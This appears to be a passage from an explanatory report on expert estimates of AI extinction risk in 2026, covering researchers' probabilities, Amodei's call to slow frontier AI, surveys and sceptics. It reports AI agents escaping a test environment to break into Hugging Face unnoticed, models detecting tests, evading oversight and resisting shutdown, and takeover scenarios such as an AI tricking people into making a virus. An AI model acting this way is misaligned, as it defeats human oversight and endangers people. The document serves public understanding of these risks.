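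The same evening Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right and that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reports that he added that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. HuffPost Greece's *Πάνω από 10% η πιθανότητα η ΑΙ να «σκοτώσει όλους τους ανθρώπους»* (2026) reproduces a follow-up that fewer newspapers quoted, in which he wrote that the risk from present models was low and that he was worried about superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement.

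The next day a BBC interviewer asked Geoffrey Hinton about Hubinger's figure. Hinton said that 10% "seems not an unreasonable estimate to me", that assuming 1% would be very foolish, and that nobody really knew how to estimate the risk (NDTV, *Could AI Kill All Humans Within 10 Years?*). He might have answered differently if the interviewer had asked about another figure.

Later that month Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance that AI leads to human extinction at 10% or more, which he called "ridiculously high". He said so in a video for the nonprofit Palisade Research, which collected testimonials from current and former company staff, according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*.

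| Who | When | What might happen | Deadline | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger | 8 September | AI kills all humans | Within a decade | Above 10% |
| Hinton | 9 September | Same | Same | 10% "not unreasonable" |
| Christiano | 9 September | Catastrophic, irreversible loss of control | One year | 4% |
| Christiano | 9 September | Same | Three years | 15% |
| Nanda | Reported 29 September | Human extinction | None reported | At least 10% |

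Christiano's two figures imply that he expects the danger to grow. If the risk is 4% in the first year, about 11.5% is left for the next two, or nearly 6% a year. He cautions that the numbers reflect how big he thinks the problem is and don't come from a model.

News coverage conflated these claims. A summary at the top of the Los Angeles Times article describes Anthropic's researchers as "estimating more than a 10% chance" that AI could wipe out humanity "this decade". Hubinger's estimate covers the decade ending in 2036, while Coxon's claim is about the decade ending in 2030 and includes no estimate. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, included Christiano among the pioneers, although Christiano's statement doesn't mention Coxon and his figures are for losing control rather than extinction.

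Hubinger's 10% matches the median answer to Grace and colleagues' question about losing control, but the estimate was for extinction alone, and within ten years.

By November Christiano sounded more worried. On the 16th he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, that without any slowdown there was a one-in-three chance of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year. He also wanted companies to pause progress on algorithms until they could stop others stealing their models and research. In lectures that month, which Christiano (2026) republished in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, he put the chance of an AI takeover at something like a coin flip if people built AI as fast and as easily as they could. Neither figure contradicts the 4%, because the first is the chance that a system could overthrow the government,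 not that it would, and the second assumes a recklessness that he hopes people will avoid.

### The chief executives agree

On 12 September, Amodei (2026) published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay whose central sentence was "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." He gave two reasons. AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. He also thought that agents as badly aligned as those in the July incident, but more capable, could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months.

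He stressed that pacing doesn't mean halting. Companies would take enough time to align and safeguard each model, and outsiders would confirm that they had. His plan has three parts:

- Every leading company gives independent evaluators the access of an employee, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult.
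- Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

Amodei wrote that a pause had made little sense in 2023 because nobody would have known what to do with the time. Models then couldn't act coherently as agents or deceive anyone significantly, he said, so studying their alignment was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He argued that an extra year or two would now be very valuable. Littman's objection about designing airbags before cars is similar, and Amodei's answer is that the systems to be made safe now exist.

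Within a day, the heads of three rival companies supported him. Elon Musk of xAI wrote "Dario is right", according to Yeni Şafak's *Top AI leaders back Amodei’s call to slow frontier development*. Sam Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators too. According to Sharma (2026), in *From AI race to AI brakes*, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind thought the essay pointed in the right direction, with details to settle, and connected it to his July proposal for a body that would test models before release.

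None of them specified a speed. Evaluators inside a company can check whether it keeps to a limit, but the companies hadn't agreed on one. Governments were also reluctant. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had already said "We can't pause", arguing that China wouldn't, and Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that both Trump and the Chinese government rejected Amodei's proposal.

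Martin, in *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, says the companies see themselves in a prisoner's dilemma, in which neither dares to slow down unless it is assured that the other will too. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 10% if two companies race, 9% if only one slows down, and 4% if both do. A company that slows down alone may lose its business while lowering the risk by only one percentage point, so it asks for an agreement that both will slow down.

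But one percentage point of extinction risk is 80 million expected deaths. An executive who believed these numbers and cared mainly about lives would slow down anyway. He could justify racing until there is an agreement only if he thought that slowing alone would gain nothing, because a more reckless rival would take the lead and push the risk back up. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at both OpenAI and DeepMind, told Reuters that the companies overstate how much of this is a coordination problem. "If you're doing a very dangerous thing, you should just slow down", he said. He described the companies' version of pacing as "don't speed up a lot". Both Anthropic and OpenAI released new models that month, though OpenAI held back a more powerful one.

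### Whether the warnings are marketing

Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public in 2026, and some sceptics suspect that talk of AI killing everyone is a way to advertise how powerful their products are. Others think the biggest companies want regulation that smaller competitors can't afford to comply with. Newspapers had reported the same suspicions in 2023, when most of the evidence was about executives.

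The advertising theory fits the researchers badly. Coxon gave up his job, as did Jon Benton, who left Anthropic shortly before him and complained that AI companies underinvest in safety. Alex Turner, who left Google DeepMind in June, agreed with Coxon that many researchers believe they are building something that could kill everyone. Hubinger still worked for Anthropic when he said publicly that it had no plan for its most important problem, an admission companies don't usually make when selling shares. Martin notes that AI stocks fell in the week after Amodei's essay. Coxon also claimed that executives tone down their fears in public, whereas a marketing campaign would exaggerate them.

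The 2025 interviews are better evidence because the participants were anonymous, so company scientists who said they expected automated research to be dangerous gained no publicity for themselves or their employers.

Still, resigning is limited evidence of sincerity, because a former employee may keep shares and may go on to work for a safety organisation whose donors respond to alarm. Palisade's videos show only people who agreed to appear in them. All of this evidence also concerns only sincerity, and someone can resign over a danger he has overestimated, particularly if people who already believe in the danger are more likely to take these jobs and then spend their days with one another.

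Doubts about the chief executives concern their proposals more than their beliefs. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei's concern is genuine, but argues that it comes second to his commercial ambitions and that all his proposals benefit Anthropic. Amodei had compared the evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf replies that banks admit supervisors because the government makes them. He has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000, and expects that an evaluator working alongside its staff for a fifth of that salary would apply for one. He would rather see the government enforce regulations and hold companies liable for harm, which people who put deployment first also want.

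OpenAI's lobbying record supports Karpf's view better than any guess about motives. In posts that Axios quotes, New York legislator Alex Bores pointed out that OpenAI had tried to weaken or defeat bills requiring outside audits in Massachusetts and other states. OpenAI can sincerely want evaluators it invites and still oppose auditors it can't dismiss, but only the auditors would be much use if OpenAI changed its mind.

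### Leaving, joining and a statement against one company

Researchers who accept the danger disagree about whether to join or leave AI companies. On 8 October Bengio published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. Christiano had joined OpenAI's board a month earlier because he thought the company could significantly reduce the risk if it rose to the occasion. He said joining was not an endorsement of its safety practices, and asked the world to judge AI companies by results that outsiders can verify.

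Each choice relies on a guess about what the company would do otherwise. Bengio's advice works if ten safety researchers leave and the company slows down because it can't replace them. If the company replaces them with ten people who care less about safety, the departures make things worse, unless publicity like that around Coxon's resignation brings in regulators.

On 18 November the Center for AI Safety, which had organised the 2023 sentence on extinction, published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The signers accused Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited Anthropic's decision in February to drop its commitments to pause unilaterally. By 24 November they had counted over 1,000 signatures.

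According to The Next Web, the signers ranged from safety researchers to accelerationists, who want AI development to go faster. They included Max Tegmark, the computer scientist Judea Pearl, and Steven Pinker, who had advised against building doomsday computers. Tegmark could sign because he believes Anthropic's warnings and thinks its conduct is reckless, while an accelerationist could sign because he thinks the conduct is normal for a technology company and the warnings are hypocritical.

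## 2025 to 2026: official expert assessments, the newest polls and the sceptics

Governments, a team at MIT and two news outlets sought out experts and asked for their views, whereas people who sign statements or resign in public are self-selected.

### The report that governments commissioned

The countries that met at Bletchley in 2023 commissioned the International AI Safety Report, a shared summary of the science chaired by Yoshua Bengio. Around 100 researchers contribute to it. An advisory panel nominated by about 30 countries, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD comments on drafts, but the writers decide what goes in. The report doesn't recommend policies.

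The report's two editions came out in January 2025 and early 2026 and cover only general-purpose AI, so a single-purpose program like COMPAS is outside their scope. The 2025 edition sorted risks into malicious use, malfunctions, and effects on society as a whole. It listed loss of control as a malfunction, alongside unreliable answers and bias. A chatbot that gives wrong medical advice and an AI that nobody can switch off therefore fall under the same heading, as systems that don't do what people meant. Conitzer and Russell argued something close to this for AAAI. The 2026 edition focused on risks that emerge at the frontier. It kept loss of control but dropped the separate chapters on bias, privacy, copyright and the environment, so people who study those harms have some reason to feel that their concerns got less space.

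When its contributors disagree, the International AI Safety Report describes the range of opinion without taking a vote. The 2025 edition reported broad agreement that existing systems couldn't cause a loss of control, and wide disagreement about the next several years. Some experts thought loss of control in that period was implausible, some thought it likely, and others gave it a modest chance but thought it bad enough to deserve attention. That description would be equally accurate whether 90 or only ten of the 100 contributors found the danger implausible.

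The 2026 edition described much the same spread of opinion. The evidence had changed more, because models had become better at planning and at telling a test from real use, which makes safety tests harder to trust. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), the edition still held that today's systems weren't capable of causing humanity to lose control. Axios says AI would first have to get much better at planning by itself over long periods, hiding its actions, evading oversight, getting into real-world systems, and resisting attempts to shut it down.

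OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face a few months after that edition appeared. According to Insider.gr's Greek version of a Bloomberg article, hundreds of agents coordinated to reach the open internet, and the researchers running the test didn't know. The incident matches at least two items on Axios' list. It doesn't prove the 2026 edition wrong, since people regained control, but it is the best evidence against the edition's reassurance, which predates it.

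### Eighteen risks above 10%

After Jacob Coxon's resignation, NDTV reported a 10% chance of catastrophic harm from AI within five years unless people introduced more safeguards. It attributed this estimate to more than 270 international experts, who never gave that figure, and presented it as less alarming than Geoffrey Hinton's.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, published in June 2026 by researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland, reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and then answer again. The rounds took place in September, October and November 2025. Each expert rated only those of the 24 risks that they knew about, by spreading 100 points over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. "Catastrophic" meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or something comparable but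 intangible, such as a worldwide collapse of democracy. They rated the risks for two futures, one in which organisations and governments carry on as they are and one in which they make "pragmatic and cost-effective" efforts to reduce the risks.

| Risk | Mean chance of catastrophe by 2030, no further safeguards | Same, pragmatic safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
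| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| AI misalignment | about 17% | 9% |
| Races between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |
| False information | 12.8% | between 5% and 10% |

Without further safeguards, 18 of the 24 risks came out at 10% or more. The 10% was only a reference level for comparing the risks. The University of Queensland (2026) combined these in its press release as "at least a 10 per cent chance" of such harms, and NDTV then dropped "at least".

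Nobody asked the experts for the chance that at least one of the catastrophes happens. If 18 risks each had a 10% chance and were unrelated, it would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85%. If they overlapped completely, so that one disaster counted under every heading, it would be no higher than the largest single figure, 21.5%. The catastrophes surely overlap a good deal, because an AI that helps someone make a weapon belongs under two headings at once. But even complete overlap gives about twice the figure in NDTV's report. (Strictly, nobody can combine the figures, because a different group of experts rated each risk, and the groups ranged from 34 people to 163.)

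However, the study's threshold for catastrophe is far below extinction. A million deaths is about one person in 8,000. The financial threshold is lower still, even though the researchers raised it from $10 billion because some of these risks already cost more than that every year. An expert could call a fraud that costs $21 billion a year catastrophic by adding up five years of losses, even if nobody died. Forecasting tournaments that set the threshold nearer 800 million deaths produced estimates between 0.01% and 0.35% for 2030. The study therefore neither supports nor undermines Evan Hubinger's estimate of a 10% chance that everyone dies within a decade.

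The sample also leans towards worry. Participants needed at least two years in a job related to AI risk or governance, or three substantial contributions to the subject, so a typical machine-learning researcher wouldn't qualify. The researchers invited 826 people from a database and through colleagues' recommendations, and 163 of them (20%) took part. The other 109 came through professional networks or a public form that allowed self-nomination. Experts rated only their own specialties, so a specialist in AI weapons judged AI weapons. The researchers acknowledge all of these limitations.

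For nearly every risk, their panel gave the most responsibility to governments and the developers of general-purpose models, and much less to the people who use AI. The researchers add that intervention by deployers or users would come too late, or be too small, to prevent the most severe harms. Narayanan and Kapoor think almost the opposite, that the best defences against a fraudulent email or a homemade pathogen are downstream of the model. The study can't settle this disagreement, because the researchers asked the panel who ought to reduce the risks, not which safeguards would work.

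The study does confirm that worry about a risk can differ from its expected severity. Overreliance on AI and unsafe use ranked eighth when the experts picked their three greatest concerns, but only twentieth by expected severity.

### Two polls from the autumn of 2026

Cybernews, a news site, polled 103 people online between 1 and 9 October. All had published or contributed to papers on AI or machine learning, including preprints, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. About 44% were in Europe, 26% in Asia and 21% in North America.

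Asked about the most advanced systems, 39.2% wanted to slow development and 15.7% wanted a temporary pause, 54.9% in total, while 25.5% wanted to keep the present pace. A month later Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported that more than half of the researchers in a new survey favoured "slowing or stopping" frontier development. This is very probably the same poll, since the description fits Cybernews's figures, though "stopping" overstates a temporary pause. The percentages correspond to 102 answers, so "more than half" means 56 people, and the share would have fallen below half if six of them had answered differently.

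The poll found support for both views of AI's dangers:

- 37.9% thought people's misuse of AI, for instance in cyberattacks, biological weapons or disinformation, was the greatest risk of the next ten years.
- 28.2% chose effects on society, such as concentrated power or weakened institutions.
- 20.4% chose misaligned AI.

The order resembles what University College London (UCL) found in 2024, but only 4% of replies to the UCL survey mentioned alignment or control. The main reason is probably that Cybernews asked people to choose from a few broad categories, while UCL let them answer in their own words. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* reports that more than four in ten respondents put the chance of an AI catastrophe this century at 10% or more, and that nearly half expected AI's effect on humanity to be good.

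Alliancy's article opens with the finding that almost two-thirds of respondents thought a major risk to humanity within five years was plausible. That figure combines the 30.4% who called it very plausible with the 33.3% who called it somewhat plausible, and the question was about an AI capable of improving itself. Only 26.2% thought such an AI already exists, and another 21.4% expected one within two years. A respondent who expects self-improving AI in 2045 could still have called the risk plausible if they were imagining what would happen if it came sooner.

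Cybernews defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it wasn't trained for. By that definition, 22.3% said AGI already exists, while 52.4% said it needs a fundamental breakthrough. These two groups may disagree mainly about what the definition requires, so better information about the models might not lead them to agree.

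In the other poll, which covered the Nordic countries, the Swedish newspaper *Svenska Dagbladet* asked 50 researchers and experts in November how likely AI was to cause "the downfall of humanity". It defined this as advanced AI causing extinction, or a comparably permanent and severe loss of human control over the future, before 2050. According to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*, the most pessimistic answers came from three mathematics professors at Chalmers, a university in Gothenburg, who put the risk at 60% to 80%. Others thought the risk was low and the evidence for a catastrophe very weak. A third group said that people know far too little to make an estimate.

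Three people are 6% of the sample, and all three work at one university, where they have probably discussed the risk. Their answers aren't three independent signs of danger, though they make a better headline than "experts disagree". The people who refused to estimate may be the most informative group, since most surveys leave them out. Suppose 20 of 50 experts decline and the other 30 give a median of 10%. A newspaper could report that the typical expert sees a 10% risk, even though four in ten experts think nobody can know.

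### Why small polls can't show a trend

In 2023, 35% of the AI authors whom Grace and colleagues surveyed preferred slower progress. We can't conclude from this figure and Cybernews's 54.9% that researchers have turned against fast progress, though they may have.

Even if Cybernews had picked its 102 respondents at random, the true share could plausibly be anywhere between about 45% and 65%, and random error isn't the poll's main problem. Two random polls of 100 people each can easily differ by 14 points when nobody has changed their mind.

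Grace and colleagues had a defined list of authors from six venues, so they could compare those who replied with the rest. "People who have contributed to papers on AI" describes a vastly larger group, and the few who answer a news site's questionnaire could differ from it. Grace and colleagues also asked about AI progress as a whole, while Cybernews asked what should happen to the most advanced systems. A researcher might want slower development of frontier models and faster progress in the rest of AI.

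Timing also makes the Cybernews results hard to interpret. Cybernews asked its questions less than a month after the heads of the leading AI companies had called for slower development, when newspapers were covering the subject heavily. Some respondents will have changed their minds for good, while others were repeating what they had read that week. A pollster can tell which only by asking similar people the same question again some months later. The Forecasting Research Institute takes a somewhat similar approach. It asks experts, experienced forecasters and the public for precise predictions about AI, then measures how accurate they turn out to be.

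### The last large survey

The most recent survey with a large and clearly defined sample of AI researchers appears to be the fourth round of AI Impacts' series. The researchers answered it in December 2024, but the results only came out in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at the same six venues in 2023. It received 2,052 responses, a rate of about 10%, compared with 15% a year earlier, and analysed 1,580 after removing people invited by mistake.

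The median chance that future AI advances cause "extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" was 10%, up from 5% in 2023. The mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. Across all three versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave 10% or more, compared with about 47% in 2023. Researchers had probably become slightly more worried, but certainly not twice as worried. As in earlier rounds, a few changed answers can move the median from one round number to the next.

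Their forecast for machines that can do every task (HLMI) also moved five years earlier, to 2042. Their forecast for the automation of every occupation was 2098. The two forecasts still contradicted each other, but the gap between them had shrunk from about 70 years to 56.

AI Impacts warns that its survey probably underrepresents researchers at the leading companies, because those companies publish less and less at the venues it draws on. These researchers sounded the most alarmed in 2026. The survey also closed 19 months before the break-in at Hugging Face. It shows that in December 2024 about half of the researchers who answered saw at least a 10% chance of something like extinction, but their successors' reaction to 2026 is unknown.

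### The sceptics after a year of alarms

Yann LeCun gave his most recent widely reported opinion in May 2026, when he called fears of extinction destructive. That was before the agents broke out and before the September warnings. The break-in at Hugging Face is a fair test of his older argument that AI will become safe gradually, as aircraft did. It was the kind of early, limited failure he would expect, and companies have been able to learn from it. But the people in charge didn't notice it while it was happening, whereas engineers would notice a jet failing a test flight.

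Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a researcher at the security firm SentinelOne and a member of OpenAI's Frontier Risk Council, said in September that the doomsday arguments "just don't really hold water" (Gulf News, *Inside the fierce debate over whether AI could truly spell humanity’s end*). He called them science fiction that appeals to a childish style of thinking, and thought the leading laboratories are drawn to them because they help to recruit "certain types of folks".

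Recruitment is a better explanation than advertising, since people who believe they are working on the most important problem in history will accept long hours. But the same belief had just led Coxon to leave, and Bengio was about to use it to urge others to do the same. Guerrero-Saade's opinion carries weight mostly because he studies real attacks for a living, and Gulf News quotes little of his reasoning on that point.

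Other experts criticise the lack of detail. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, argues that a scientific claim must be open to disproof, or it resembles a religious argument (interview in Bulgarian in Vesti.bg's *Наистина ли изкуственият интелект ще убие всички ни?*). Coxon partly concedes this, writing in September that it was "very difficult to convey specific scenarios".

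"AI will kill everyone by 2036" is a poor scientific claim, because nobody would be left to record it if it came true. Parts of it are easier to test, such as whether models behave differently when they detect a test and whether agents get out of test environments. Researchers worried about extinction predicted both, and have some right to count them as evidence. There is least evidence for how a machine would then kill eight billion people.

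Biology is the usual answer to how AI could cause human extinction. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project finds it easy to imagine a much smarter AI tricking somebody into making a virus, since researchers already ask their AI assistants which experiments to run. Nate Soares thinks an AI might not even need a person and could work in an automated laboratory. Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon who also has a doctorate in microbiology, compares automated virology to tipping Lego pieces onto the floor and expecting them to assemble themselves. Producing and spreading a pathogen would be difficult and delicate even with a perfect design.

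Xing's objection works well against an AI that only has text to work with. It is weaker against Larsen's version, in which trained people do the delicate work without knowing what it is for. The defence then depends on those people, their colleagues and their suppliers noticing something odd, and nobody has measured how reliably they would. Even a virus that killed a billion people would leave seven billion alive. Both sides tend not to discuss how a terrible pandemic would lead to extinction, because those who are worried think a superintelligence would find a way and the sceptics don't think a superintelligence will exist.

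RAND has examined the scenarios one at a time, which is closer to what Khlaaf asks for. According to Gulf News, it concluded that AI could not at present cause the use of nuclear weapons, because of strict safeguards, but that this might change if militaries built AI into the chain of decisions or if an AI got unauthorised access. People can check this claim, and governments can learn from it what to avoid.

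Khlaaf does warn, in a *WIRED* article summarised in Mediafax's *De la accidente nucleare la pierderea locurilor de muncă*, that using today's models to operate nuclear systems could cause catastrophic failures. She objects that people discuss extinction without quantifiable evidence, while dangers that engineers could assess rigorously go unexamined.

Sayash Kapoor, who also answered *WIRED*, expects that in the next few years AI may give attackers a temporary advantage in computer security, because automated tools find weaknesses faster than defenders can adapt. In 2025 he and Narayanan had used computer security as their best example of defenders keeping up, so this is a real concession, though limited to a temporary advantage. Bengio told the magazine that he fears the race for dominance between the United States and China and between companies, and wants to slow the most advanced systems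 so that society can prepare its defences. Both think the defenders are short of time. Bengio would hold back the models to give them more, whereas Kapoor, who expects any such delay to last only months, would rather put the effort into the defences.
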